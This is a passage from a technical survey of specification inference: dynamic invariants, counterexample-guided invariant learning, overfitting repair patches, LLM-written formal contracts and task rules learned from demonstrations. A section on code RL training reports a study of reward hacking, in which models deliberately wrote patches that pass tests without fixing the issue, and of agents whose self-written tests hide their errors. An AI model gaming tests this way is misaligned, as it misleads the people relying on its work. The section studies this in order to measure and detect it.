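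Undergraduates reviewing a stack class had the highest error rate on incorrect invariants. The class had 55 correct invariants and 30 incorrect ones, and on average the students misjudged 25.5% of the correct ones and 58.6% of the incorrect ones. A reviewer with those error rates would keep about 41 correct invariants and 18 incorrect ones, losing a quarter of the correct invariants while reducing the incorrect share of the set only from 35% to 30%.

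Neither program complexity nor the students' grades or experience clearly explained the errors. The students worked on paper, under time pressure and without tools. In an earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst, participants with an automatic checker usually found it easy to remove incorrect invariants.

### Searching for the missing run

*Feedback-Driven Dynamic Invariant Discovery* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presents iDiscovery, a tool that automates the search for tests that would refute an invariant. The tool inserts each of Daikon's invariants into the program as an assertion and applies symbolic execution. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of specific values, collects the conditions for following each path and uses a solver to find inputs that meet them. If some path violates an assertion, the solver's input for that path refutes the invariant. iDiscovery adds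 the new tests to the suite, reruns Daikon and repeats this until the invariants stop changing.

One of the programs tested with iDiscovery controls a wheel brake. The initial tests set the pedal position to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which covers every branch of the code that reads the position. From these tests, Daikon inferred that the position is never negative and is less than a variable that equals 100. The solver returned positions of −1000 and 100, which refuted both invariants. Daikon then inferred that the position is at most 100, and a test at 101 refuted that too. For one version of an aircraft collision-avoidance program, iDiscovery reduced 207 invariants to 59, even though symbolic execution had generated the initial tests.

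Invariants that survive checking may still be false, because a program can have too many paths to explore. On a model of the Apollo lunar module's autopilot, iDiscovery finished within its 20-hour limit only after the researchers restricted the search.

A refuted invariant may also belong in the specification. The engineers may intend that no other component ever sends the brake controller a negative position, but symbolic execution can establish only that the code accepts one. Similarly, Staats and colleagues left preconditions, the conditions on a procedure's inputs, out of their study because they express how people intend to use the code, which a tester cannot know from the code alone.

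*Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) applies a similar search to rules about the order of events. Its tool, DICE, infers such rules from a test suite, looks for tests that violate them, and then infers a state machine from the rules and the new runs. *Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction* (Harder, Mellen and Ernst, 2003) builds a test suite by adding a candidate test only if it changes the properties that Daikon infers.

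### Checking a candidate against the program

A verifier can check a loop invariant without tracing the whole loop. As in the fib_19 problem, the invariant must be true when the loop starts and imply the assertion when the loop ends. It must also be inductive, meaning that one pass through the loop from any state the invariant allows leads to a state it also allows.

*ICE* (Garg, Löding and colleagues, 2014), short for implications, counterexamples and examples, matches each condition on an invariant with a type of counterexample. If the candidate is false at the start, the verifier returns a positive counterexample, a state that the invariant must include. If it is too weak to prove the assertion, the verifier returns a negative counterexample, a state that the invariant must exclude. If it is not inductive, the verifier returns an implication counterexample, a pair of states where any invariant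 that includes the first must also include the second.

Consider this loop, in which x is a whole number:

```
x = 0
while x < 10:
    x = x + 2
assert x = 10
```

A run of the CEGIS loop with these counterexamples might go as follows:

| Round | Candidate | Verifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > 0 | Positive: include 0, the starting value |
| 2 | x ≥ 0 | Negative: exclude 11, where the loop would end with x ≠ 10 |
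| 3 | x ≤ 10 | Implication: include 9 only if 11 is included |
| 4 | x ≤ 10 and x is even | Correct |

The program never reaches 9 or 11, but the verifier returns them because the candidates allow them, and the proof fails as long as the candidates do. In round 3 the learner already has to exclude 11, so it must exclude 9 too. If it excludes only 9, the next counterexample is the pair 7 and 9, followed by 5 and 7, and the loop never ends, so the learner has to generalize from 9 to all odd numbers.

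A verifier that gives only positive and negative counterexamples can rule out correct invariants. Suppose the candidate is "x is even, at most 10 and not −2". It is true at the start and strong enough, but one pass takes −4 to −2, so it is not inductive. A verifier limited to single states must require the learner either to include −2, which rules out the correct invariant "x is even and between 0 and 10", or to exclude −4, which rules out "x is even and at most 10", also correct. The implication counterexample leaves both available. Garg and colleagues found that earlier methods chose arbitrarily in such cases, which could prevent the learner from finding the simplest invariant.

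Their example shows how a learner can overfit. A loop searches an array of 100 entries for the value 1 and sets j to 1 when it finds it. The program guarantees that entry p is 1, for some p from 25 to 74. The right invariant is that j = 1 once the loop counter i has passed p. A learner given states with small values of p and states near the end of the loop could easily propose "if i > 50, then j = 1". This candidate fits every positive and negative example, even though 50 appears nowhere in the program. An implication from i = 50 to i = 51, with j still 0, refutes it because the candidate holds in the first state but not in the second.

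Programs with function calls or several threads need another type of counterexample. Suppose a procedure calls a function, and the learner has to infer the procedure's invariants and a description of the function's results. A check can fail because a state allowed by the invariant before the call and a result allowed by the description together lead to a state that the invariant after the call excludes. The learner could fix this by changing either invariant or the description. *Horn-ICE Learning for Synthesizing Invariants and Contracts* (D'Souza, Ezudheen and colleagues, 2017) therefore lets an implication have several premises. If the learner accepts all of them, it must also accept the conclusion. Logicians call rules of this form Horn clauses.

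### The cost of inference

Excluding 9, then 7, then 5 is an extreme form of overfitting, because each candidate rules out only the states that the verifier has already returned. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) studies how much faster a learner can be if it generalizes well. In one of its examples, a number stored in n bits starts at zero, changes only by even amounts and must never be all ones. A setting that stays fixed during each run determines which bit is the units bit. The invariant needs only n short clauses, each stating that the units bit is zero under one of the settings. A learner that excludes one bad state at a time needs a number of queries exponential in n, while one that drops irrelevant bits from each counterexample needs about n².

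Dropping too much is also a mistake, because the candidate then excludes states that the program can reach. Feldman and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing how much to generalize makes inference efficient for every program. Their result covers programs with true-or-false variables and learners limited to queries of the form "if α is true before a step, is β true after it?" In the worst case, any such learner needs exponentially many queries to find a reasonably short invariant or establish that there is none.

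Unlimited computing power does not change this. The result is surprising because the number of short candidates is only exponential, so a learner that could eliminate half of them with each question would finish quickly. The proof shows that these questions cannot always eliminate that many.

An ICE learner proposes a candidate invariant and learns whether a program step preserves it, so the condition before the step (α) is always the same as the condition after it (β). Feldman and colleagues construct a class of programs for which such learners need exponentially many queries. A simple version of PDR, an algorithm common in hardware verification, needs only polynomially many for the same programs because it can choose α and β separately. Feldman and colleagues also prove that learning from implication counterexamples is harder than learning from examples labelled as included or excluded.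 Implication counterexamples spare the verifier from assigning arbitrary labels, but they give the learner less information. These are all worst-case results, and existing tools solve many ordinary loops.

### Small formulas and language models

One practical guard against overfitting is to prefer short invariants. Garg, Neider and colleagues, in *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, build the invariant as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a state that ends in "include" or "exclude". Their starting point is a standard algorithm that chooses each question by information gain. For a group with p states to include and n to exclude, it computes the entropy

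$$-\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n},$$

which is 0 for a group of one kind and 1 for an even mixture. The information gain of a question is the amount by which it reduces the average entropy. Suppose that, for the loop that adds 2, the learner must include 0, 2 and 10 and exclude 7, 9 and 11. Asking whether x is even separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1, while asking whether x is at most 10 gains only 0.19. The learner would first propose "x is even". The verifier would respond with 12, and the next tree would also ask whether x is at most 10.

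Machine-learning systems usually prune decision trees to reduce overfitting, accepting a few errors on the training examples to get a simpler tree. Garg, Neider and colleagues turned pruning off, because an invariant that contradicts even one counterexample cannot be right. To limit overfitting, they relied instead on the preference for small trees and on the verifier. They also adapted the measure of gain to account for implications, because learners that ignored implications when choosing questions could fail to converge even on simple programs. The adapted learners found invariants for all of the roughly 50 programs in the experiments.

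Language models can propose the parts of an invariant from the program's text, which ICE learners have no access to. In *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model suggests simple statements about the variables. A search procedure combines these into candidate lemmas, and a solver checks each one. The tool keeps every lemma that passes and assumes it when checking the next. In the loop above, "x ≤ 10" fails by itself because 9 leads to 11. Once LimICE has accepted "x is even", 9 is no longer a possible state and "x ≤ 10" passes. LimICE then sets aside the negative and implication counterexamples that the accepted lemma already handles, so later lemmas do not have to fit them. If the suggestions run out, a decision-tree learner looks for the missing lemma.

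Fan and colleagues compared LimICE with other tools on programs with linear and nonlinear arithmetic, allowing ten minutes per program. The tools with language models all used DeepSeek V3.2.

| Tool | Source of candidates | Linear, of 367 | Nonlinear, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimICE | Language model, then decision trees | 349 | 47 |
| Clause2Inv | Language model | 311 | 38 |
| LaM4Inv | Language model | 292 | 31 |
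| ICE-DT-Interval | Decision trees | 263 | 16 |
| LoopInvGen | Search over formulas | 207 | Not compared |
| LIPuS | Reinforcement learning | Not compared | 20 |

The 54 linear problems that Fan and colleagues adapted from a competition's collection were much harder. LimICE solved 37 of them, and the next best tool solved 22. With a small Qwen model of seven billion parameters, LimICE still solved 326 linear problems, but only 32 nonlinear ones. The weaker model solves fewer problems, but its answers are just as reliable because the CEGIS loop checks them exactly.

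### True of the program, but not intended

A checked invariant is true of the program and strong enough to prove the assertion, but it does not show that the program does what its programmer intended. Suppose the programmer meant the loop above to process ten items, numbered 0 to 9, but typed 2 instead of 1. The loop skips half the items, yet "x is even and at most 10" is still a correct invariant, and the verifier still proves that x is 10 at the end. If the assertion were trivially true, even an invariant that allows every state would pass.

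Staats and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants to assume that the code was right and to judge the invariants only against its current behaviour. Outside such a study, someone has to compare the invariants with the intended property. Ernst and colleagues describe two programmers who used Daikon while extending a text-replacement program. The programmers expected one index to be strictly less than another whenever a certain function started, but Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal. They looked up the runs in which the indices were equal and found that the program was writing past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed the bug, although the program came with 5,542 tests. Daikon's invariant accurately described the faulty program, and the programmers found the fault only because they had expected a strict inequality.

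## Test suites used as specifications

Much software has no specification apart from its tests. Tools that repair or write code often treat these tests as the complete specification and accept any program that passes. They then have no verifier to reject a program that passes by accident.

### Patches that pass the tests

An automated repair tool starts from a buggy program and at least one failing test, generates changes to the code (patches) and keeps those that make every test pass. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, call a patch plausible if it passes the original tests. A plausible patch is correct if it behaves like the fix the developer intended, and otherwise it overfits the tests. Suppose a form for airport codes wrongly accepts codes of any length, and its tests check that it rejects a two-letter code and accepts a three-letter one. Requiring exactly three letters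 is a correct patch. Requiring at least three is also plausible, but it overfits because the form would still accept longer codes.

In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from early repair systems and found that most of the plausible ones were wrong. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some had not passed the tests in the intended sense, because the test scripts checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output. Long and Rinard later found that plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A tool that stopped at an early plausible patch could therefore find fewer correct repairs when its search space grew. Richer grammars cause similar trouble in counterexample-guided synthesis, but there the verifier rejects the wrong program, so the only loss is time.

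Researchers have built detectors to filter out overfitting patches that pass the tests. Some run extra tests, some look for suspicious patterns in the code, and some are trained classifiers. Zhang, Shang and colleagues built a classifier that correctly classified 88% of 2,274 patches pooled from more than 30 repair tools. Its precision and recall imply that about half of the 2,274 patches were correct, a much higher share than repair tools usually produce.

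Williams and colleagues tested six other detectors on more realistic proportions of correct and incorrect patches. They used 819 patches from ten older repair tools run under the same conditions, of which 129 were correct, and 170 patches from a language model, of which 63 were correct. If a detector with the 88% classifier's error rates examined the 819 patches, about two in five of those it approved would be incorrect, because most of the 819 are incorrect.

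The researchers asked how many patches a developer would have to inspect before finding a correct one. If K of N patches are correct, the probability that n random picks include at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{N-K}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With ten patches, two of them correct, it takes eight random picks to be at least 95% sure. A detector that keeps both correct patches and three wrong ones leaves at most four to inspect, so a decent detector could save a lot of work. The real ones mostly did not. Across 45 bugs that the older tools had managed to fix, random picking matched or beat each detector on 71% to 96% of the bugs. (The researchers left out a sixth detector, which crashed on more than half of the older tools' patches.)

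This comparison is somewhat biased against the detectors. Ties count in favour of random picking, and for 16 of the bugs every patch was correct, so a detector could at best tie. The researchers also assumed that a developer would inspect every incorrect patch the detector had kept before reaching a correct one. The averages are closer but no more encouraging, at 8.5 to 11.3 inspections per bug with a detector and 9.0 with random picking. One detector kept 92% of the correct patches but also kept 65% of the overfitting ones. Another rejected 87% of the overfitting patches, along with more than half of the correct ones.

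### Coding agents and stronger tests

A coding agent working on a whole repository often writes its own test to reproduce a reported problem, then revises its code until the test passes. Wu and colleagues, who audited 33 studies of repair tools and agents in November 2026, point out that such a test is no longer independent evidence. If the agent misread the problem, the test may contain the same misreading.

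One of the audited studies measured this on 449 tasks with models from 2024 and 2025. Of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated tests, 50 failed tests that the researchers had withheld. After the model revised its patches using the generated tests as feedback, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of them failed the withheld tests. Revision therefore added a net 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the generated ones. For GPT-4o, the net gains were 9 and 13.

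Adding tests can catch more wrong patches, but a patch that fails a new test is not necessarily wrong. The PatchDiff study examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Running all of the developers' tests exposed 68 of the patches as wrong. Generated tests found 260 that behaved differently from the reference fix, the one the project had adopted. People inspected 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A generated test may use an input for which nobody has specified the correct behavior, or expose something that the reference fix does by accident.

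Added tests can also be too strict. In another project, SWE-ABS, researchers checked the tests they had added to SWE-bench Verified and found that some tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference fix. After they revised or removed those tests, the strengthened suite still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had previously passed.

Test suites written by language models tend either to reject correct patches or to accept wrong ones. On a benchmark of 619 tasks, the best configuration produced tests that failed before the reference fix and passed after it for 59% of tasks. The tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one for only 9% of tasks. The 9% figure depends on how many patches the benchmark samples. The benchmark also labels patches using the original test suites, so some patches labeled correct may themselves overfit.

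### Wrong fixes in training data

When a model learns from its own attempts at coding tasks, the tests determine which attempts are rewarded, so a gap in the tests rewards the wrong behaviour. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens.

The main dataset contained 5,016 records of an agent solving tasks, which researchers had used to train a coding model. They had kept each record because its patch passed the task's tests. Rajan took one patch per task from 12 repositories, excluding copies of the reference fix, and compared how the patch and the fix behaved. For each task, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on several inputs and marked the ones that the issue described. The script ran twice on the reference fix, to exclude inputs with unstable results, and once on the patch. This gave results for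 873 patches, all of which had passed their tests:

| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| First model reviewer judges the patch wrong | 60 | 6.9% |
| Both model reviewers judge it wrong | 56 | 6.4% |

The first two rows come from running the code. The others come from the judgments of language models, and no person labelled any of the cases. Most of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. The 19.4% that Rajan treats as an upper bound is one only for the inputs that the scripts tried. In a second training set, 16.7% of the patches differed from the reference fix on an input the issue describes, and the first model reviewer judged 5.4% wrong. In a sample from a third set, model reviewers judged 2.3% wrong.

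Rajan tested whether models could deliberately write patches that passed a task's tests without solving the issue, and counted a task only if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, or 32.0% when it could not see part of the reference fix. The success rate therefore depends on the model as well as the tests. Without the comparison to the reference fix, the rate would also have been inflated, because 28 of 91 supposedly wrong patches that Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the fix matched it.

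Rajan then had a model write tests to exclude the wrong patches. Of 105 tests with a clear outcome, 65 failed on the reference fix, so adding them would have penalized the right answer. Using a model as a judge to sort the tests did not help much. Rajan could check 61 of its claims that a test blocked a wrong patch, and only 31 were right. Requiring each new test to pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch worked better, and produced tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes Rajan eventually identified in the main dataset.

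A test written against one wrong patch may catch others. On another benchmark, Rajan wrote new tests for eight tasks on which 12 passing patches were known to be wrong, and ran them on all 437 passing patches for those tasks. The new tests rejected 31 patches, including those 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so it is unclear how many are wrong and how many the tests rejected by mistake. It is also common for tests to reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks.

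The effect on training is less certain. Rajan makes no claim about it, but cites one experiment on small programming problems in which leaky tests changed held-out performance by 0.20 percentage points. Rajan also cites other work which found that models that learn to exploit coding tests can later misbehave in unrelated ways.

### A contract that passes the verifier

A formal contract can cover inputs that no test includes. Its precondition defines which inputs a method has to handle, and its postcondition defines the acceptable results. Language models can write such contracts from code or from a description, and researchers use tests to select or score them.

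Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, discuss a contract that a model wrote for changeCase, a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. In simplified notation, it reads:

```
requires 'A' <= c <= 'z'
ensures  if 'a' <= c <= 'z' then 'A' <= result <= 'Z'
```

Computers store characters as numbers, with the capitals first, then a few symbols such as the underscore, then the small letters. The contract therefore has these consequences:

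| Input | Correct result | Results the contract allows |
|---|---|---|
| b | B | Any capital letter |
| B | b | Anything |
| _ | _ | Anything |
| + | + | None specified, as the input is excluded |
| ~ | ~ | None specified, as the input is excluded |

The verifier accepts the contract because the method does return a capital for every small letter. But the precondition is too strong, since it excludes characters that the method handles correctly, and the postcondition is too weak. The verifier detects neither problem, and would also accept a contract that required nothing.

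An older way to score a contract is to make small changes to the code and count how many of the altered programs, called mutants, fail verification. Of 33 mutants of changeCase, 36% failed with this contract, 9% with an empty one and 94% with an exact one. The exact contract could not reach 100% because two mutants behave like the original. The score ranks the three contracts sensibly but does not show which clause to fix. Removing the faulty precondition raises the score only to 39%, and this gain comes from a technical failure of the verifier on one mutant.

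Misu and colleagues instead score each clause in both directions:

| Test | The contract should | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept it | Precondition too strong |
| Input on which the method fails | Reject it | Precondition too weak |
| Valid input with its correct output | Accept the pair | Postcondition too strong |
| Valid input with an altered output | Reject the pair | Postcondition too weak |

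The verifier checks each case using the specific values, without the method's code. Pairing each of the five inputs above with the outputs Q and 7 gives ten wrong outputs. The contract accepts three of the five inputs. It accepts all five correct outputs, since the postcondition does not constrain the output for an excluded input. It rejects only one of the ten wrong outputs, 7 for the input b. The remaining score does not apply because no input makes changeCase fail. Removing the precondition raises the number of accepted inputs to five, but the contract still rejects only one wrong output, which points to the postcondition as the cause of that low score.

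One study scored 14,934 contracts that were written by six language models and two older tools and had passed the verifier. About 65% accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs, but only 36% also rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Nearly a quarter had no postcondition.

The older tool Houdini had the highest pass rate because its preconditions were often contradictory. It starts with many candidate clauses and deletes those that the verifier refutes, but the verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 91% of its verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, which makes any postcondition trivially true. Daikon's postconditions tended to repeat the runs it had seen. For a method that computes absolute values, a typical postcondition listed three inputs and three results.

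### Scores with positive and negative tests

Several benchmarks now test whether contracts accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with positive and negative tests for 189 problems in the Lean language. One problem is to remove the element at a given position from a list. Removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], counting from zero, should leave [1, 2, 4, 5]. The negative outputs are [1, 2, 4], which is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an earlier element, and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes a later one. Each violates a different part of the correct postcondition, so a contract that omits any one part accepts a wrong output. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, wrote adequate contracts for 52.3% of the problems.

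Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Many of their negative tests come from contestants who had tried to break each other's solutions, so they target mistakes that people really make. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, used 420 methods from real Python and Java projects and replaced negative tests with mutants. A postcondition counts as correct if the original method never violates it during the project's tests, and as complete if every mutant also does violate it. (Agarwal and colleagues call a contract that rejects wrong outputs "sound" instead.)

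| Benchmark | Model | Accepts all correct behaviour | Also rejects all wrong behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus-SpecGym | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Verus-SpecGym | GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Verus-SpecGym | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| POSTCONDBENCH | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| POSTCONDBENCH | GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the gaps between the columns are more informative than the absolute values. Ranked by positive tests alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be well ahead of GPT-5, although GPT-5 wrote more complete postconditions. Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 cases in which a correct postcondition had missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the cause was a weak constraint on the return value, which was often a number or other simple value.

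A model can understand a problem well enough to solve it and still write a wrong contract for it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong contract. Asking the model to judge its own contracts could not replace running tests, because it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

### What tests catch and what they miss

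Tests can expose a bad postcondition even when the code has passed verification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each program came with tests, and the verifier had to prove every expected result from the contract alone, ignoring the method's code. This makes an ordinary positive test much more demanding. In one example, a method searches a list and returns the position of a value, or −1 if the value is absent. A model's first postcondition did not exclude results below −1. The code satisfied it, but the verifier could not prove any of the expected results, so all the tests failed.

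Among 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the tests caught seven contracts that were weak or incomplete even though the code had verified against them. With feedback from the verifier, a combination of two models eventually produced contracts that passed for 98.2% of the 110 programs. The researchers then compared the contracts for all 110 with expert versions and found that 106 were logically equivalent.

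In the other four contracts, the precondition was too weak or the postcondition too strong, and the original tests had missed this. One contract for the search method required the first position at which a value occurs, because the code returns that position, although the description allows any position where the value occurs. To catch such errors, the researchers used statements that the verifier should fail to prove. One such statement is that searching for 3 in the list 3, 2, 1, 3 must return position 0. If the verifier can prove it, the postcondition is too strong. With this feedback, the model corrected all four contracts.

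Feedback from tests also helped on cases the agents had not seen. Misu and colleagues gave three coding agents the four scores from one set of tests and evaluated the final contracts on another. The share of tasks with an adequate postcondition rose by 3 to 16 percentage points, although in three of the six comparisons the gain could have been due to chance. However, two of the agents produced fewer contracts that passed the verifier, partly because stronger postconditions are harder to prove.

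All of these scores depend on the tests behind them. Two programmers who rated 100 contracts by hand agreed with Misu and colleagues' combined score on 67. POSTCONDBENCH's scores depend on tests because Zhang and Zhai keep a mutant only if the project's own tests detect it. They found that removing half of the mutants written by a language model, or five of the eleven types of mechanical change, barely altered the scores, but the projects' tests had detected all the remaining mutants too. Those tests execute about 99% of the lines in the chosen methods but still leave many inputs untried.

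If the tests for changeCase execute every line but never use the letter A, a mutant that leaves A unchanged passes them all, so the procedure discards it. A postcondition that wrongly requires A to stay unchanged, but is exact for every other character, would then count as both correct and complete.

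## Learning goals from demonstrations and designed rewards

A demonstration shows someone completing a task, and a learner must work out which parts of the behaviour the task required. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner infers a reward that would explain the behaviour, so a robot can pursue the same goal from a new starting point or on a new map. Other methods infer a logical formula. With both approaches, the examples are usually all positive, because few people would crash a robot to show what it should avoid.

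*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a robot that moves one tile at a time on a grid. The robot must reach a recharge tile without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must also visit a drying tile before it recharges.

### What the demonstrator always did

Suppose an operator steers the robot through five successful runs. In every run, the robot recharges, avoids lava and dries off after getting wet. It may also happen to recharge at the left-hand tile, stay out of the bottom row and finish within twenty steps each time. All six patterns are candidate requirements. Even though the operator made no mistakes, the runs alone don't show which three were intended.

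A successful run can refute a rule only by breaking it. If a sixth successful run ends at the right-hand tile, the rule that runs must end at the left-hand tile is too strong. But no successful run can show that a rule is too weak. For example, a rule that allows everything fits any set of demonstrations.

A learner may also be able to infer little about order from one run. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives an example in which the demonstrator has to visit one region before another. In the first run, the shortest route through both regions visits them in the required order, so the run fits "visit both in any order" equally well. The learner needs a second run, in which the required order makes the route longer, to tell the two rules apart. Even then, it must assume that the demonstrator avoids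 needless detours.

### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make a different assumption. In their model, the demonstrator satisfies the intended rule with some probability $a$ and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. Let $r$ be the probability that random actions satisfy the rule. A path that satisfies it is then $a/r$ times as likely in the model as under random actions, and a path that breaks it is $(1-a)/(1-r)$ times as likely. The learner estimates $a$ as the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule. With $n$ demonstrations, the rule's weight is approximately

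$$\exp\left(n\left[a\ln\frac{a}{r} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-r}\right]\right).$$

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between the two success rates. A formula and its negation would receive the same weight, so the researchers exclude any formula that the demonstrations satisfy less often than random behaviour does.

The following weights use invented values for the random paths:

| Rule | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random paths that satisfy it | Weight |
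|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1 |
| Never touch lava | 5 of 5 | 50% | 32 |
| Never touch lava, and recharge | 5 of 5 | 10% | 100,000 |
| Never touch lava, and recharge at the left-hand tile | 5 of 5 | 5% | 3,200,000 |
| The same rule, if one run ended at the right-hand tile | 4 of 5 | 5% | 14,000 |

The score penalizes formulas that random behaviour would often satisfy, which counters rules that are too weak. It also favours accidental restrictions, because a stricter rule is harder to satisfy by chance. If all five runs end at the left-hand tile, the rule that requires this tile beats the intended rule by a factor of 32. If even one run ends elsewhere, the stricter rule falls behind the intended one.

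Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when several rules accept the same demonstrations and each is stricter than the next, the strictest scores highest. Their search algorithm uses this result to skip the looser ones. The result also implies that a rule allowing only the five demonstrated paths would outscore every looser rule that accepts them, if the learner could output it. The learner cannot output such a rule because the formulas in its hypothesis class mention only the colours of tiles and cannot list paths.

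In their experiment, the robot already knew that it should recharge and avoid lava, and had to find the missing requirement from five demonstrations. The class contained 930 formulas in temporal logic, which describes the order and history of events. After about 95 seconds, having computed the random success rate for only 172 of them, the algorithm returned

$$H\big((\text{recharge} \wedge P\,\text{water}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{water}\; S\; \text{dry})\big).$$

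Here $H$ means "at every step so far", $P$ means "at some step so far" and $S$ means "since". The formula means that whenever the robot is on a recharge tile and has been in water, it must have stayed out of water since it last visited a drying tile. This is exactly the intended rule, but the experiment used only one grid and one small class of candidate rules that included the intended one.

Real demonstrations can lead a learner to infer an accidental requirement. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) recorded 71 demonstrations in which six people set a dinner table. The intended rule was to avoid a centrepiece, place every piece the meal needed, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With one of the priors, the most probable formula also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Nobody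 had asked for this order, but the demonstrators had followed it in 67 of the 71 runs.

Shah and colleagues used a likelihood that favours such a rule, because each added clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. They set the penalty for violations so that one demonstration that breaks a formula cancels the support of four that satisfy it, and the four exceptions were too few to remove the fork rule. The researchers point out that extra orderings do not lead to incorrect behaviour, since a robot that always places the fork first still sets the table correctly. However, the formula is too strict for checking other people's work, because it would reject a table set correctly in a different order.

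Another likelihood gave no extra weight to stricter formulas. On a simulated task with four points to visit in a fixed order, it favoured simple formulas that every demonstration satisfied but that left out much of the order. The results also depended on the prior. One that favoured long chains of ordered steps found more of the required orderings from a few demonstrations, but tended to add unnecessary orderings. With another prior, the intended rule for the dinner table was always among the five most probable formulas.

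### Supplying the missing failures

A learner that knows roughly how efficient the demonstrator is can infer some negative examples. Chou and colleagues assume that each demonstration's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the minimum for the task. Suppose cost is the number of steps, a demonstration takes 12 steps, and $\delta$ is 0.2. Every acceptable run then takes at least 10 steps, so any nine-step path must break the intended rule. If a planner finds a nine-step path that the current candidate allows, the candidate is too weak, and the path becomes a counterexample in a loop much like CEGIS.

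This loop does not remove accidental requirements that every demonstration meets, because a stricter rule doesn't create more efficient paths. The algorithm instead looks for the shortest formula that fits the demonstrations. It also needs the assumption that the demonstrations are efficient, because if it assumed only that they were successful, even a formula that is always true would fit them. Chou and colleagues prove that stronger assumptions about the demonstrator's efficiency leave a smaller set of consistent formulas.

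In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) present DISS, an algorithm that guesses the labels. Their example again uses the grid with water and lava, but wind now pushes the robot down one tile in 1 of 32 moves. In one demonstration, the robot tries to move left, slips into the water, goes to a drying tile and then heads for a recharge tile.

DISS starts with a candidate task and measures how surprising the demonstration would be if the robot were pursuing it. The surprise is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a planner assigns to the demonstrated path. This planner favours actions that help complete the task but is otherwise as random as possible. If the task is only to recharge and avoid lava, the detour to the drying tile is surprising, because a robot in the water could have gone straight to a recharge tile.

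DISS then looks for a path whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstration less surprising, such as the direct path from the water to the recharge tile. The current candidate accepts this path, so DISS relabels it as a failure and samples a new task that fits all the labels so far. A task that requires drying rejects the direct path and explains the detour. DISS repeats these steps and occasionally returns to one of the better earlier candidates, because an invented label, unlike a counterexample from an exact verifier, may be wrong.

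The tasks take the form of finite automata, diagrams of states that change as the robot meets tiles of different colours. This class is infinite and includes automata that memorize the demonstrations, so DISS needs a prior. It minimizes

$$U(\varphi) = \text{size}(\varphi) + \theta\, h(\varphi),$$

where size is the length of the automaton's description, $h$ is the total surprise of the demonstrations and $\theta$ sets their relative importance. An extra state is worth adding only if it reduces the surprise by enough to pay for its description. The researchers added two more preferences, which the baseline with random guesses needed in order to work. They removed blank tiles from the examples and merged repeated colours, so that the automata would tend not to count steps.

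In one experiment, DISS was given the rules that the robot should recharge and avoid lava, and it found a probable automaton from one incomplete demonstration in fewer than six rounds. In a second experiment, it was given two complete demonstrations but neither rule. In both experiments it learned that the robot has to dry off between water and recharging, and in the second it also learned that touching lava is a permanent failure. The automata it found were much more probable than those found by two baselines, one that tried automata in order of size and one that chose at random where to change a path.

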